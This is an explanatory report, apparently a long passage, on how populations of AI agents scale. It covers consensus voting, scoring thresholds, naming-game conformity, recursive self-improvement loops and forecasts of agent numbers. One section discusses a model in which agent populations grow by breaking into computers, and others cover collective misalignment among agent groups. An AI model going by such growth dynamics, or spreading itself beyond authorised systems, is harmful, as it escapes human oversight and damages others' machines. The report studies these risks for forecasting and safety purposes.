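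*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) applied this approach to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent worked out a single move, and the system sampled answers for that move until one answer had a set lead over the others. It completed the puzzle without an error.

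The agents were given the method for solving the puzzle, so the experiment tested whether they could carry out a known plan rather than find one. The moves also had to be made in order, so adding agents made the result more reliable, but each step still had to wait for the one before it. Very few research problems come with such a plan or divide so neatly into steps.

Voting on small steps can stop random mistakes from building up, but it can't remove mistakes that the agents share. If all of them misread the same kind of position, and that kind occurs once in every 10,000 moves, they will make about 100 errors in a million moves, whether there are nine agents or nine thousand.

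## Whether large populations behave differently from small ones

Shared mistakes and coordination overhead build up gradually as a group grows, so tests on small groups give some warning of them. Behaviour that appears only above a certain group size is harder to predict. Projecting from small groups to much larger ones means assuming that no such behaviour first appears between the sizes researchers have tested and the sizes in the projections.

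### Thresholds and pass marks

Some apparent thresholds come only from how people score results. Suppose larger groups get more of the 50 figures in a flood report right, but the council accepts the report only if all 50 are right.

| Agents | Chance that each figure is right | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 95% | 8% |
| 100 | 99% | 61% |

Groups seem to acquire the ability to write an acceptable report somewhere between 10 and 100 agents if the council counts only accepted reports, but they improve steadily from the start if it counts correct figures. An easier pass mark would also move the jump. If the report had only ten figures, a single agent would pass 35 per cent of the time.

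A true threshold stays at about the same group size when researchers change the scoring. To find one, they need to give partial scores and test several group sizes on either side of it. The jump in accepted reports still matters to the council, but the share of correct figures in small groups would have helped predict it.

### A critical population size

A population can have a true threshold even if its abilities improve smoothly. Crawley and Tanaka show this with a mathematical model from October 2026, in which a population of *N* agents gains and loses members. In each period of length τ, the population loses a fraction μ of its members and makes one joint attempt to add new ones. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*N*), and a success adds κ new members for every existing one. On average, the population changes at the rate

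τ d*N*/d*t* = *N* × (κ*p*(*N*) − μ).

The population grows when additions exceed losses, so *p*(*N*) must be greater than μ/κ. If the members instead made separate attempts, each with the same chance of success, doubling the population would double both additions and losses. The population would then either grow at every size or shrink at every size. A critical size can appear only if larger groups succeed more often.

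Crawley and Tanaka assume that they do, and use the formula

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) × (*N*/*N*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−β</sup>.

Here *N*<sub>0</sub> is the size of a group that someone has tested and *p*<sub>0</sub> is its success rate. The number β measures the gain from collaboration, since each doubling of the group multiplies the remaining chance of failure by 2<sup>−β</sup>. Setting *p*(*N*) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

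*N*<sub>crit</sub> = *N*<sub>0</sub> × ((1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − μ/κ))<sup>1/β</sup>.

In the paper's worked case, the largest tested group has 16 members and succeeds 10 per cent of the time, but growth requires a success rate of 20 per cent. With a β of 0.035, the critical size is about 463 members. The table gives the average gains and losses per period if κ is 1 and μ is 0.2.

| Members | Success rate | Added | Lost |
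|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 15.6% | 15.6 | 20 |
| 463 | 20.0% | 93 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 221 | 200 |

Growth changes direction at a population of 463, although the success rate doesn't jump there. A smaller population shrinks, which lowers its success rate and makes it shrink further, while a larger one keeps growing. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

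The equation describes only averages. With the values in the table, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure by 0.8. Near the critical size, a few lucky or unlucky attempts could therefore matter more than whether the population started at 400 or 500.

Halving or doubling β also changes the critical size enormously, but has little effect on a group of 32.

| β | Success rate with 32 members | Critical size |
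|---|---|---|
| 0.0175 | 11.1% | About 13,400 |
| 0.035 | 12.2% | About 463 |
| 0.07 | 14.3% | About 86 |

Even if researchers observed 1,000 attempts by a group of 32, chance alone would typically shift the measured success rate by about one percentage point, which is roughly the difference in success rate between a critical size of 463 and one of 13,400.

Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model and don't claim that it predicts precisely. They fitted the success formula to OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on tests of web search and software security. Each fit uses only three data points, so many other curves would also fit and give very different results for larger groups. The estimates of β range from 0.025 to 0.328, depending on the test and on how much reasoning each agent did. The security estimates alone, from 0.025 to 0.069, would put the critical size in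 the worked case anywhere between about 90 and 1,800. Neither test measures whether a population can add members.

Other assumptions can remove the threshold. If μ is at least as large as κ, no population grows even if every attempt succeeds. A bottleneck, such as a single agent that checks everyone's work, can make the success rate level off as the group grows. In the paper's example, the critical size rises to about 550, and every population shrinks if β is below about 0.026.

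Crowding can have a stronger effect. If useful work peaks at 1,500 members and then declines, only populations between about 760 and 2,610 grow. No population grows if β is below about 0.033. The model also assumes that a success adds members in proportion to the existing population. If it added a fixed number instead, losses would exceed additions once the population was large enough.

### Agreement by luck or by bias

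Experiments on shared conventions have covered a wider range of group sizes than most experiments on joint work. Many use a naming game, in which agents meet in pairs, each choose a name for something and remember what others chose. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that language-model agents can settle on a shared name without anyone directing them. The groups sometimes favoured one name even though individual agents had no preference.

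In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) examines how much of this agreement comes from luck. In his model, each agent has a probability of using each name. A speaker picks a name at random according to its own probabilities, and the listener shifts its probabilities towards that name. The listener thus treats a chance choice as evidence, and may pass it on. If the council's agents have no preference between "flood wall" and "flood barrier", they may all end up using the same term, but which one is a matter of luck. Tanaka calls this process memetic drift.

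In a larger population, each chance choice has less influence on the whole, so a slight bias is more likely to decide the outcome. With two names, the favoured one wins with a probability of about

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*Nmh*/α</sup>),

where *h* is the strength of the bias, *m* is the number of names in each message, and α is how far a listener shifts towards what it hears. If *h* is 0.01, *m* is 1 and α is 0.2, the favoured name wins 60 per cent of the time with 8 agents, 73 per cent with 20 and 98 per cent with 80.

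Tanaka ran a similar game in which agents based on GPT-4o chose between "Dog" and "Cat". With 8 agents, the winner varied from run to run, while with 800 it was consistently "Cat". At the sizes in between, the outcome gradually depended less on luck and more on bias. Someone who tested only 8 and 800 agents would miss this gradual change and might conclude that large groups behave differently in kind.

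Larger groups also took longer to agree. In experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the total number of exchanges grew roughly with the square of the number of agents, so each agent in a group ten times as large needed about ten times as many exchanges.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied naming games with four models and eleven pairs of words, many chosen because models tend to be biased about them. As the population grew, one word became increasingly likely to win, until it won every time. The population size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

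Single agents running on Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". This reversal is probably gradual, because the chance that a group settles on "gay" generally rises with its size and may simply pass 50 per cent at six. Whether groups appear to settle on the same word every time also depends on the number of runs. If a word loses all of 1,000 runs, its chance of winning the next could still be about 3 in 1,000.

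Two cases where large groups failed to agree at all are better evidence for a change in kind. Small groups of Llama agents settled on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", but agreement became less common beyond a certain size. Flint and colleagues calculated that in an infinitely large population, agreement on either "less" or "more" is unstable, so small groups probably reach it by chance. Even here, the share of groups that agree falls over a range of sizes.

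### Social temperature and the pull of the majority

El and colleagues use a theory from the physics of magnets. In a magnet, each atom tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat makes its direction more random. In the model, an agent's chance of voting yes depends on its own leaning and its neighbours' votes, with separate weights for friendly and unfriendly ties. A "social temperature" sets how randomly agents respond to these influences.

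At a high temperature, yes and no votes roughly balance and the group never settles. At a low temperature, the group settles into agreement or into two opposing camps. The group's overall opinion fluctuates most at a critical temperature between the two. On average, the communities for each model and type of question were below this critical temperature, which helps to explain why agents with weak opinions became more decided as they talked. Friendly ties also had much more influence than unfriendly ones, so agreement was more likely than a lasting split.

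This threshold is a temperature, not a number of agents. In physics, a phase transition in the strict sense requires an infinitely large system, so groups of 32 can show only a gradual version of it.

In one test, El and colleagues applied the theory to a community of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It predicted the agents' next opinions with a balanced accuracy of about 80 per cent, a measure that gives equal weight to opinions that change and opinions that stay the same. Because the test changed both the models and the group size, it can't isolate the effect of size. The researchers leave that to future work.

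*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures the effect of size more directly, using groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents running on three models. The researchers measured how likely an agent was to choose an opinion as the share of the group already holding it varied, and the curve had the same shape at every group size.

In larger groups, the majority's influence on agents stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the agents' bias towards one opinion tended to weaken. Larger groups were therefore slightly more likely to follow a majority that contradicted their bias. These changes are gradual, but they could change the outcome in a group where the two influences are almost balanced. So a study of 50 agents may underestimate the risk in larger groups, even though the same kind of curve describes both.

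### Learning a shared language with 1,000 agents

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (November 2026) provides more evidence of continuity. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues trained populations of small neural networks, much simpler than language models, to communicate about pictures. A speaker sees two objects and sends one of 100 symbols to identify one of them, and a listener has to work out which. Every agent takes both roles, learns from each exchange and partly imitates the speakers it hears.

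| Agents | Successful exchanges | Chance that two agents use the same symbol for a scene |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.97% | 91.23% |
| 100 | 97.40% | 91.62% |
| 1,000 | 95.89% | 92.01% |

A hundredfold increase in population barely changed how widely the agents shared a language, and communication became only slightly less reliable. There is no sign of a threshold in this range, but the researchers tested only three population sizes and could have missed a temporary change between them.

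The small fall in success could still matter in longer tasks. The failure rate rose from about 1 per cent to 4 per cent. If a job required ten successful exchanges in a row, and failures were independent, the chance of completing it would fall from 90 per cent to 66 per cent. A pass-or-fail test of such a job would make the difference between the populations look much larger.

The result also depends on giving agents in every population the same amount of practice. Each agent took part in about 100,000 exchanges on average, so the smallest population needed 500,000 exchanges in total and the largest needed 50 million. With only 500,000 exchanges, agents in the largest population would have had about 1,000 each and might have communicated much less successfully.

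How the agents interacted mattered much more than how many there were. In another test with ten agents, half only spoke and half only listened. They still communicated successfully about 98 per cent of the time, because the listeners had learned each speaker's own symbols. But the chance that two speakers used the same symbol was under 2 per cent, compared with 94 per cent when every agent both spoke and listened.

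### What tests of small groups can rule out

Hammond, Chan and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that the risks of groups cannot be inferred from single agents. Suppose two shopping assistants are each told to bid one pound more than the highest rival offer. Either would behave sensibly alone, but together they would keep raising the price. Testing them separately might not reveal this fault, because it lies in the combination of their instructions.

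*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* supports this argument with experiments in which agents competed for shared resources, handed work along a chain or made decisions together. Group-level problems appeared frequently in repeated trials. The paper concludes that these problems cannot be reduced to the failures of individual agents.

The naming games show that this conclusion depends partly on what researchers measure. A single agent's first choice was often a poor guide to the group's choice, but researchers could predict the group's behaviour from a single model when they also measured how it responded to others. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after each of 1,365 possible histories of up to five exchanges, then used these probabilities to simulate thousands of agents. The results closely matched those from running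 the models directly.

Tests on small groups can therefore put limits on some risks in large ones. A test with two shopping assistants is enough to reveal the bidding problem, and tests at several sizes can show whether a problem is getting worse. In a news release from City St George's, the London university where two of Flint's team work, the researchers warn that testing a single group size is not enough, because behaviour can change qualitatively at another. Crawley and Tanaka similarly propose enlarging populations in steps, with testing at each step.

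Such limits hold only if agents respond to one another the same way in larger groups. This is a safe assumption in the simulated naming games, where agents choose between only two words and remember no more than five exchanges. The researchers have already measured every history an agent can encounter, however large the population.

Agents doing open-ended work have no such restriction. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, for example, new forms of cooperation appeared at 128 and 1,024 agents. Small-group tests are therefore much better at limiting the risks from a known response repeated many times than the risks from responses that agents haven't yet had the chance to show.

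## Whether more agents would bring still more agents

The agents in Crawley and Tanaka's model multiply by breaking into computers. Agents could also multiply lawfully, by earning money for more chips or by helping find ways to run more agents on each chip. Most forecasts of the number of agents assume that growth will continue at past rates. If the agents' own work sped up growth, these forecasts would be too low.

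A feedback loop doesn't always raise the growth rate. If 100 agents bring about 50 more in a year, and the resulting 150 bring about 75 more the next year, the number grows by half each year. The growth rate rises only if the 150 bring about more than 75.

### Earnings, software and research

Agents earn money, which their owners can spend on chips for more agents. A hypothetical company's chips cost $100 million and bring in $80 million a year. After electricity, wages and interest, $50 million is left for new chips, so the company's hardware grows by 50 per cent. To keep up that pace, each new batch of chips has to earn as much per dollar as the one before. If the company doubles its agents and the price of their work halves, revenue stays at $80 million while the electricity bill goes up. This cycle of reinvestment therefore needs demand that grows with the number of agents, or chips that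 get cheaper as fast as the agents' work does.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside investors still finance most of what AI companies spend. The recent growth in chips is therefore weak evidence that agents' earnings could sustain that growth.

Better software can reduce the computing each agent needs, so more agents can run on the same chips. This becomes a feedback loop only if the extra agents contribute to the next improvement, by doing research or helping to fund it. Developers also have to use the freed computing for more agents instead of larger models, and the improvements must not run out. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this last limit with a program that is 50 per cent efficient, which can at best become twice as fast.

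Agents can also do research that improves software and chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that developers can use better software almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. The research loop can sustain itself only if agents can do nearly all of the work and each improvement adds enough research capacity to offset the greater difficulty of finding the next one.

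*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats efficiency gains like population growth in economic models, because they increase the number of automated researchers. Without these gains, that number is fixed, and making the researchers more capable can't by itself keep growth exponential.

Loops that are each too weak to make progress accelerate can do so together. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress accelerates if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. A research loop of 0.6 and an earnings loop of 0.5 would each fade out alone, but together they exceed that threshold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the combined strength is decisive. In its simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of other research leads within six years to a singularity,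 the point at which the equations reach infinity. Nothing real can be infinite, so some limit outside the equations would have to slow growth first.

### A thousand times as many researchers

The research loop depends on how much more a larger workforce can achieve. The standard formula is

effective input = *N*<sup>λ</sup>,

where *N* is the number of researchers working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers achieve twice as much. Lower values allow for duplicated work and for steps that have to wait for one another.

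| λ | Effect of doubling the researchers | Effect of a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 times the input | 16 times |
| 0.55 | 1.5 times | 45 times |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 126 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000 times |

If λ were 0.4, a company would need about 178,000 times as many researchers to gain what a thousandfold increase achieves at 0.7.

Forecasters' values for λ are largely guesses. In one online discussion, a participant judged values by whether their consequences sounded reasonable, and settled on about 0.55 while considering 0.4 plausible. At 0.4, a thousand researchers achieve as much as a hundred working 2.5 times as fast, but also only as much as one researcher working 16 times as fast. Only the first of these seemed believable. It was also unclear whether everyone in the discussion meant the same thing by λ, since some versions include shortages of computing. Zarov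 and colleagues found exponents of 0.41 and 0.66 for lines of code, which fall in the same range, but writing code is not the same as doing research.

We can't determine λ from historical growth either. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues take from the economist Charles Jones, technology *A* grows at a rate proportional to *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>, where *L* is the research workforce and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When technology grows steadily, its growth rate divided by that of the workforce equals λ/β. A λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.3 therefore fits the past as well as a λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.525. But if the workforce suddenly grew a thousandfold, research would initially speed up 16 times with the first pair of values and 126 times with the second.

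### A ceiling on useful researchers

Even with a low λ, the formula allows research to go arbitrarily fast, given enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a study for Epoch AI, considers this implausible. Today's engineers couldn't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of them joined, because they need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements. Doubling the number of researchers may not help at all if both halves make the same discovery.

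Trammell's model therefore includes "parallelization technology", meaning whatever helps researchers divide work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Software that coordinates teams of agents is an example. Effective research input is the smaller of the input available and the input this technology can put to use.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 research agents and could use 100,000. Its number of agents grows tenfold a year, while the number it could use grows threefold.

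| Year | Agents available | Agents the company can use | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 million | 2.7 million | 1 million |
| 4 | 10 million | 8.1 million | 8.1 million |
| 5 | 100 million | 24.3 million | 24.3 million |

The company sees no sign of a ceiling for three years, but by the fifth year three quarters of its agents add nothing. Trammell thinks research has historically lacked researchers more often than ways to use them. If so, we can learn little from past growth rates about where the ceiling is.

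The long-run result depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research input, automated research can produce runaway growth, as in the usual models. If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than the technology that the research improves, growth still runs away but takes longer to do so. If the ceiling rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make that rate climb indefinitely, even with millions of automated researchers.

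One reason for a ceiling is that some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. Agents also have to avoid overlapping plans and learn from one another's results. They may be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share complete records. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling considerably, but only once, when agents take over from people.

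The study is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same research problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether the ceiling had moved. The pandoc experiment by Zhan and colleagues covered part of this, but its task was not a research problem and the coordination tools stayed the same.

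### How strong the research loop is now

Once AI does all the research, the ratio λ/β, usually called *r*, determines whether progress accelerates. If *r* is above 1, the workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now within about a year and a half.

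Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is today, while people still do much of the work. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their figures, tripling training efficiency adds about 7 points. They set *r* at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. The loop then sustains itself if those 7 points triple research effort, which requires each point to raise effort by about 15 per cent.

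In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that its model Claude made them four times as productive. The benefit was close to zero in early 2025, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since then, so productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, tripling efficiency raises research effort only about 1.9-fold, and an acceleration would fade out. The strengths of the loops must add up to 1 to prevent this. The research loop supplies about 0.56, so the earnings loops would have to supply the remaining 0.44, but Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated them.

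The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the required gain to about 7 per cent per point, below the estimated 9 per cent. But the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. If the engineers were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point, too low at either rate of efficiency growth. Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The gain per point is probably also rising as agents take over more of the work.

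Better agents may also help in ways this calculation leaves out. *TasteVal* (2026) tests research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Better taste gets more progress out of the same computing, and *TasteVal* estimates that this benefit doubles with every 4.6 points on the index. Using this estimate in the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, raised the share of simulations in which better taste alone led to runaway progress from 51 to 88 per cent. This result assumes that AI has already taken over all coding and that taste keeps improving at the same rate.

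### What the laboratories have measured

AI companies have published measurements of how much their own agents contribute. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The number of lines added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic has since reported that, across research and development as a whole, the share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

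OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's spending on agents rose from close to zero in February to about $600 a day in late August.

These figures are good evidence that agents do much more of the work than a year earlier, but weaker evidence that research is going faster, because spending and computing are inputs, and more lines of code don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Rapid growth in the use of agents could even mean that the returns to research are low. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year but efficiency is not, *r* is below 1.

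### Ten billion times as much computing, and two imagined economies

The number of agents could grow enormously even if growth did not accelerate. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly trends: 1.5-fold growth in computing per dollar, 2.5-fold growth in hardware investment and threefold growth in efficiency. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. If this continued for ten years, effective computing power would grow by a factor of 10 billion, enough to run about 10 billion agents for every one today.

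Investment is the least likely of these trends to last. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, $100 billion would become about $950 trillion after ten years, several times the world economy's current annual output. The projection therefore already depends on AI greatly enlarging the economy. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that better hardware and software alone would bring at least a fourfold improvement each year, or about a millionfold in ten years. An AI job that costs $1 billion today would then cost just under $1,000. They caution that more advanced AI may need much more computing, in which case the same hardware would run fewer agents.

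The economic effect depends on whether agents can replace people or only assist them. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, simulates both cases up to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes people more productive but never replaces them, so human population growth limits the number of researchers. In "Agent World", agents do any job at least as well as a person and can copy themselves. The economy grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster in Agent World than in Tool World (median 2.6).

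A lead of 2.6 percentage points in annual growth makes an economy about 1.7 times as large after 20 years, and a lead of 3.8 points makes it about twice as large. Sytsma gives a higher average ratio for 2045, stated in different places as three, 3.6 and nearly four. A few simulations in which Agent World becomes several orders of magnitude larger probably raise the average and account for much of this gap, so the median is a better guide to a typical case.

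The two factors that best predicted the gap were investment in computing and the number of agents that a given amount of computing provides. In about 2 per cent of simulations, where agents were inefficient and computing scarce, Tool World grew faster. Sytsma acknowledges that the overall result is unsurprising, since only one of the two worlds has a workforce limited by the number of humans. The model keeps the returns to research at historical values, so it doesn't include a ceiling like Trammell's. It also assumes that the agents are safe and that the transition costs nothing.

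### Memory, power and pauses

Memory chips limit the earnings loop directly, because extra revenue can't increase their supply until factories expand. Data centres also need power and sites. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

Better software can get around some of these limits, but testing it also takes computing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a formula in which extra researchers are a poor substitute for computing. Under this formula, if computing is fixed, unlimited automated researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. That limit depends heavily on the formula's exponent, ρ. If researchers and computing have equal weight, the limit is 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>, which is 32 at the value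 of −0.2 that Forethought considers, but only 4 at −0.5 and about 1,000 at −0.1. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the one attempt to estimate how well researchers can replace computing was inconclusive.

Time is also a constraint. A large training run can take three months or more, though developers can keep improving the model afterwards. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once developers can no longer shorten the time between generations of AI.

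A deliberate pause could affect the loops differently from a shortage. If companies stopped training new models, the research loop would weaken, but the number of agents could rise for a while because the freed chips could run more of them on existing models. A pause meant to limit the number of agents would also have to cover running them or making more chips.

Companies could instead move some of their agents from improving AI to other work, such as safety. In the equations of *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), moving a constant share of them only delays runaway growth. If half the agents moved and λ were 0.7, runaway growth would take about 1.6 times as long to arrive. To slow growth to an ordinary exponential, the share would have to keep rising as AI improved, to 47 per cent at ten times today's capability and 85 per cent at a thousand times.

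## How far the growth can be predicted

Projections of the number of agents, and of what they achieve together, can go wrong in three ways. The forecaster may misjudge an input, such as the number of agents a chip can run. Growth may follow a different curve from the one the forecaster chose. Or people may change their plans, sometimes because they have read the forecast. Better measurements can correct the inputs and larger experiments can help identify the curve, but forecasters still cannot know in advance what companies, investors and governments will decide.

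### How errors multiply

Suppose a forecaster multiplies four factors: the number of chips, the share of them that run agents, the number of agents per chip, and the share of time each agent is busy. The result is 100 million busy agents, but each factor could be three times too high or too low. If all four are three times too low, the true number is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times the estimate, or 8.1 billion. If all four are three times too high, the true number is about 1.2 million.

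Independent errors partly cancel out because they are unlikely to all be in the same direction. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, the typical size of the total error grows with the square root of the number of factors. Four independent threefold errors therefore typically produce the same total error as two threefold errors in the same direction, which is a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Applying that factor in either direction gives a range of 11 million to 900 million.

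Real cases usually fall between these extremes, because some errors have a common cause. A forecaster who underestimates the demand for agents will probably underestimate both how many chips companies buy and what share of those chips will run agents. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of OpenAI's human-equivalent workers has a 750-fold interval, or about 27-fold in either direction.

Studying the least certain factor helps most. If one of four factors is uncertain tenfold and the other three are each uncertain threefold, the total is uncertain by about 20-fold when the errors are independent. Learning the tenfold factor exactly would reduce this to less than sevenfold, while learning the other three exactly would reduce it only to tenfold.

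### Four curves through the same measurements

In the pandoc experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the copies passed 33.89 per cent of the tests with one agent, 50.94 per cent with 128 and 55.06 per cent with 1,024. The table extends these results with four different curves, and the predictions depend heavily on which curve is used.

| Curve | 2,048 agents | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
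| Same gain for every doubling | 56.4% | 59.6% | 68.7% | 77.8% |
| Levels off at 100% | 56.4% | 59.2% | 66.4% | 72.3% |
| Levels off at 65.5% | 56.2% | 58.3% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| Rises to a peak, then falls | 56.0% | 57.4% | 55.1% | 43.4% |

The first curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale through the last two results, with a gain of about 1.4 points per doubling. The second also passes through the last two results and uses the success formula of Crawley and Tanaka, in which each doubling removes a fixed share of the remaining failures. The third passes through all three results and has the equation

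score = 65.5 − 31.6 × *N*<sup>−0.16</sup>,

so each doubling closes about a tenth of the gap to 65.5 per cent. The last is a parabola on the logarithmic scale, again through all three results, and peaks at about 58 per cent with 32,000 agents.

The highest and lowest estimates are 34 points apart at 100 million agents but only about two points apart at 10,000. An experiment with 10,000 agents, ten times as many as in the biggest so far, might therefore not show which curve is right, because without repeated runs a two-point difference could be due to chance. Small errors in the scores also grow as the curves are extended. If the score for 1,024 agents were one point higher, the straight line would be 6.5 points higher at 100 million.

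These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they come from a single task that does not have enough work for so many agents. With a million agents, there would be nearly ten for every line of pandoc's code. The line also cannot stay straight indefinitely, since it would pass 100 per cent at about 7 trillion agents.

### Fifty billion connected devices

Forecasts of the number of agents are too recent to have a long track record, but forecasters have predicted the growth of a new kind of machine before. Converge Digest's *Ericsson's Vestberg* (2010) reported on 14 February that Hans Vestberg, head of the network equipment maker Ericsson, had predicted 50 billion connected devices by 2020. Six weeks later, in an interview with Fortune (2010), he called the figure a "vision". Ericsson gave its reasons in *More than 50 Billion Connected Devices*, which assumed, for example,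 that 3 billion subscribers would have the means to buy information around the clock.

In 2011, Dave Evans of the network company Cisco also predicted 50 billion devices by 2020, and in 2012 IBM forecast a trillion by 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Popular Internet of Things Forecast of 50 Billion Devices by 2020* (2016). Ericsson later lowered its own forecast for 2020 to 26 billion, as Total Telecom reported, but people kept quoting 50 billion.

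IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020) put the number of active connected devices at the end of 2020 at 21.7 billion. About 10 billion were phones and computers, and the other 11.7 billion were "internet of things" devices such as cars, meters and factory machines. Ericsson's forecast was therefore 2.3 times too high. A small error in the growth rate can produce a gap this large over ten years, since the number of devices had to grow only 8 per cent a year more slowly than Ericsson expected.

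| Forecaster and year | What it counts | Forecast | Later count | Forecast ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson, 2010 | All devices in 2020 | 50 billion | 21.7 billion | 2.3 |
| Ericsson, about 2015 | All devices in 2020 | 26 billion | 21.7 billion | 1.2 |
| IDC, 2016 | Internet of things in 2020 | 28.1 billion | 11.7 billion | 2.4 |
| Gartner, 2016 | Internet of things in 2020 | 20.8 billion | 11.7 billion | 1.8 |
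| IoT Analytics, 2018 | Internet of things in 2025 | 21.5 billion | 21.1 billion | 1.0 |
| IoT Analytics, 2020 | Internet of things in 2025 | 30.9 billion | 21.1 billion | 1.5 |

IDC and Gartner, whose forecasts of agents are now among the most quoted, both expected the number of devices in the internet of things to more than triple between 2016 and 2020. A later count was less than double even Gartner's 2016 figure of 6.4 billion. Part of the error may come from differing definitions, because IDC counted 9 billion devices in 2016.

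Newer forecasts were not always more accurate. IoT Analytics raised its forecast for 2025 by almost half, partly because of rapid growth in China, but the earlier forecast was close to the figure in the table's last two rows. That figure, from IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025), is an estimate for the end of 2025 based on data from the first half of the year.

Even the present number of devices is hard to establish, according to IEEE Spectrum. Analysts add up sales and subtract the devices probably thrown away, but they often can't tell how many of the rest ever go online. Bill Morelli of the research firm IHS Markit estimated that owners switch on about 90 per cent of communication devices, but that perhaps only half of cars and accessories ever connect. Counts of agents have the same weakness if they include unused ones.

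### One billion agents by the end of 2025

The deadline for at least one target number of agents has already passed. When the business software company Salesforce introduced its agent product, Agentforce, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, announced a "vision" of one billion agents by the end of 2025.

Salesforce's results for the year to January 2026 include 29,000 Agentforce deals and 2.4 billion "agentic work units", a new measure of tasks agents have completed, but not the number of agents (Salesforce, 2026). Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that Agentforce had about 22,000 to 23,000 customers. To reach a billion agents, the average customer would have needed about 44,000, and the average agent would have completed two or three tasks since the product's launch. Salesforce almost certainly missed the target by a wide margin, unless it counted agents that did practically nothing.

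The number of work units was still growing by 57 per cent a quarter, a rate that would increase it about sixfold in a year. So use of a product can grow very fast even when the number of agents falls far short of what its seller promised.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of how many agents there will be can affect the number. Peter Middleton of Gartner told IEEE Spectrum that forecasts of connected devices help companies decide whether to enter a market and investors decide where to put their money. If investors believe that billions of agents are coming, they may pay for the chips that make this possible.

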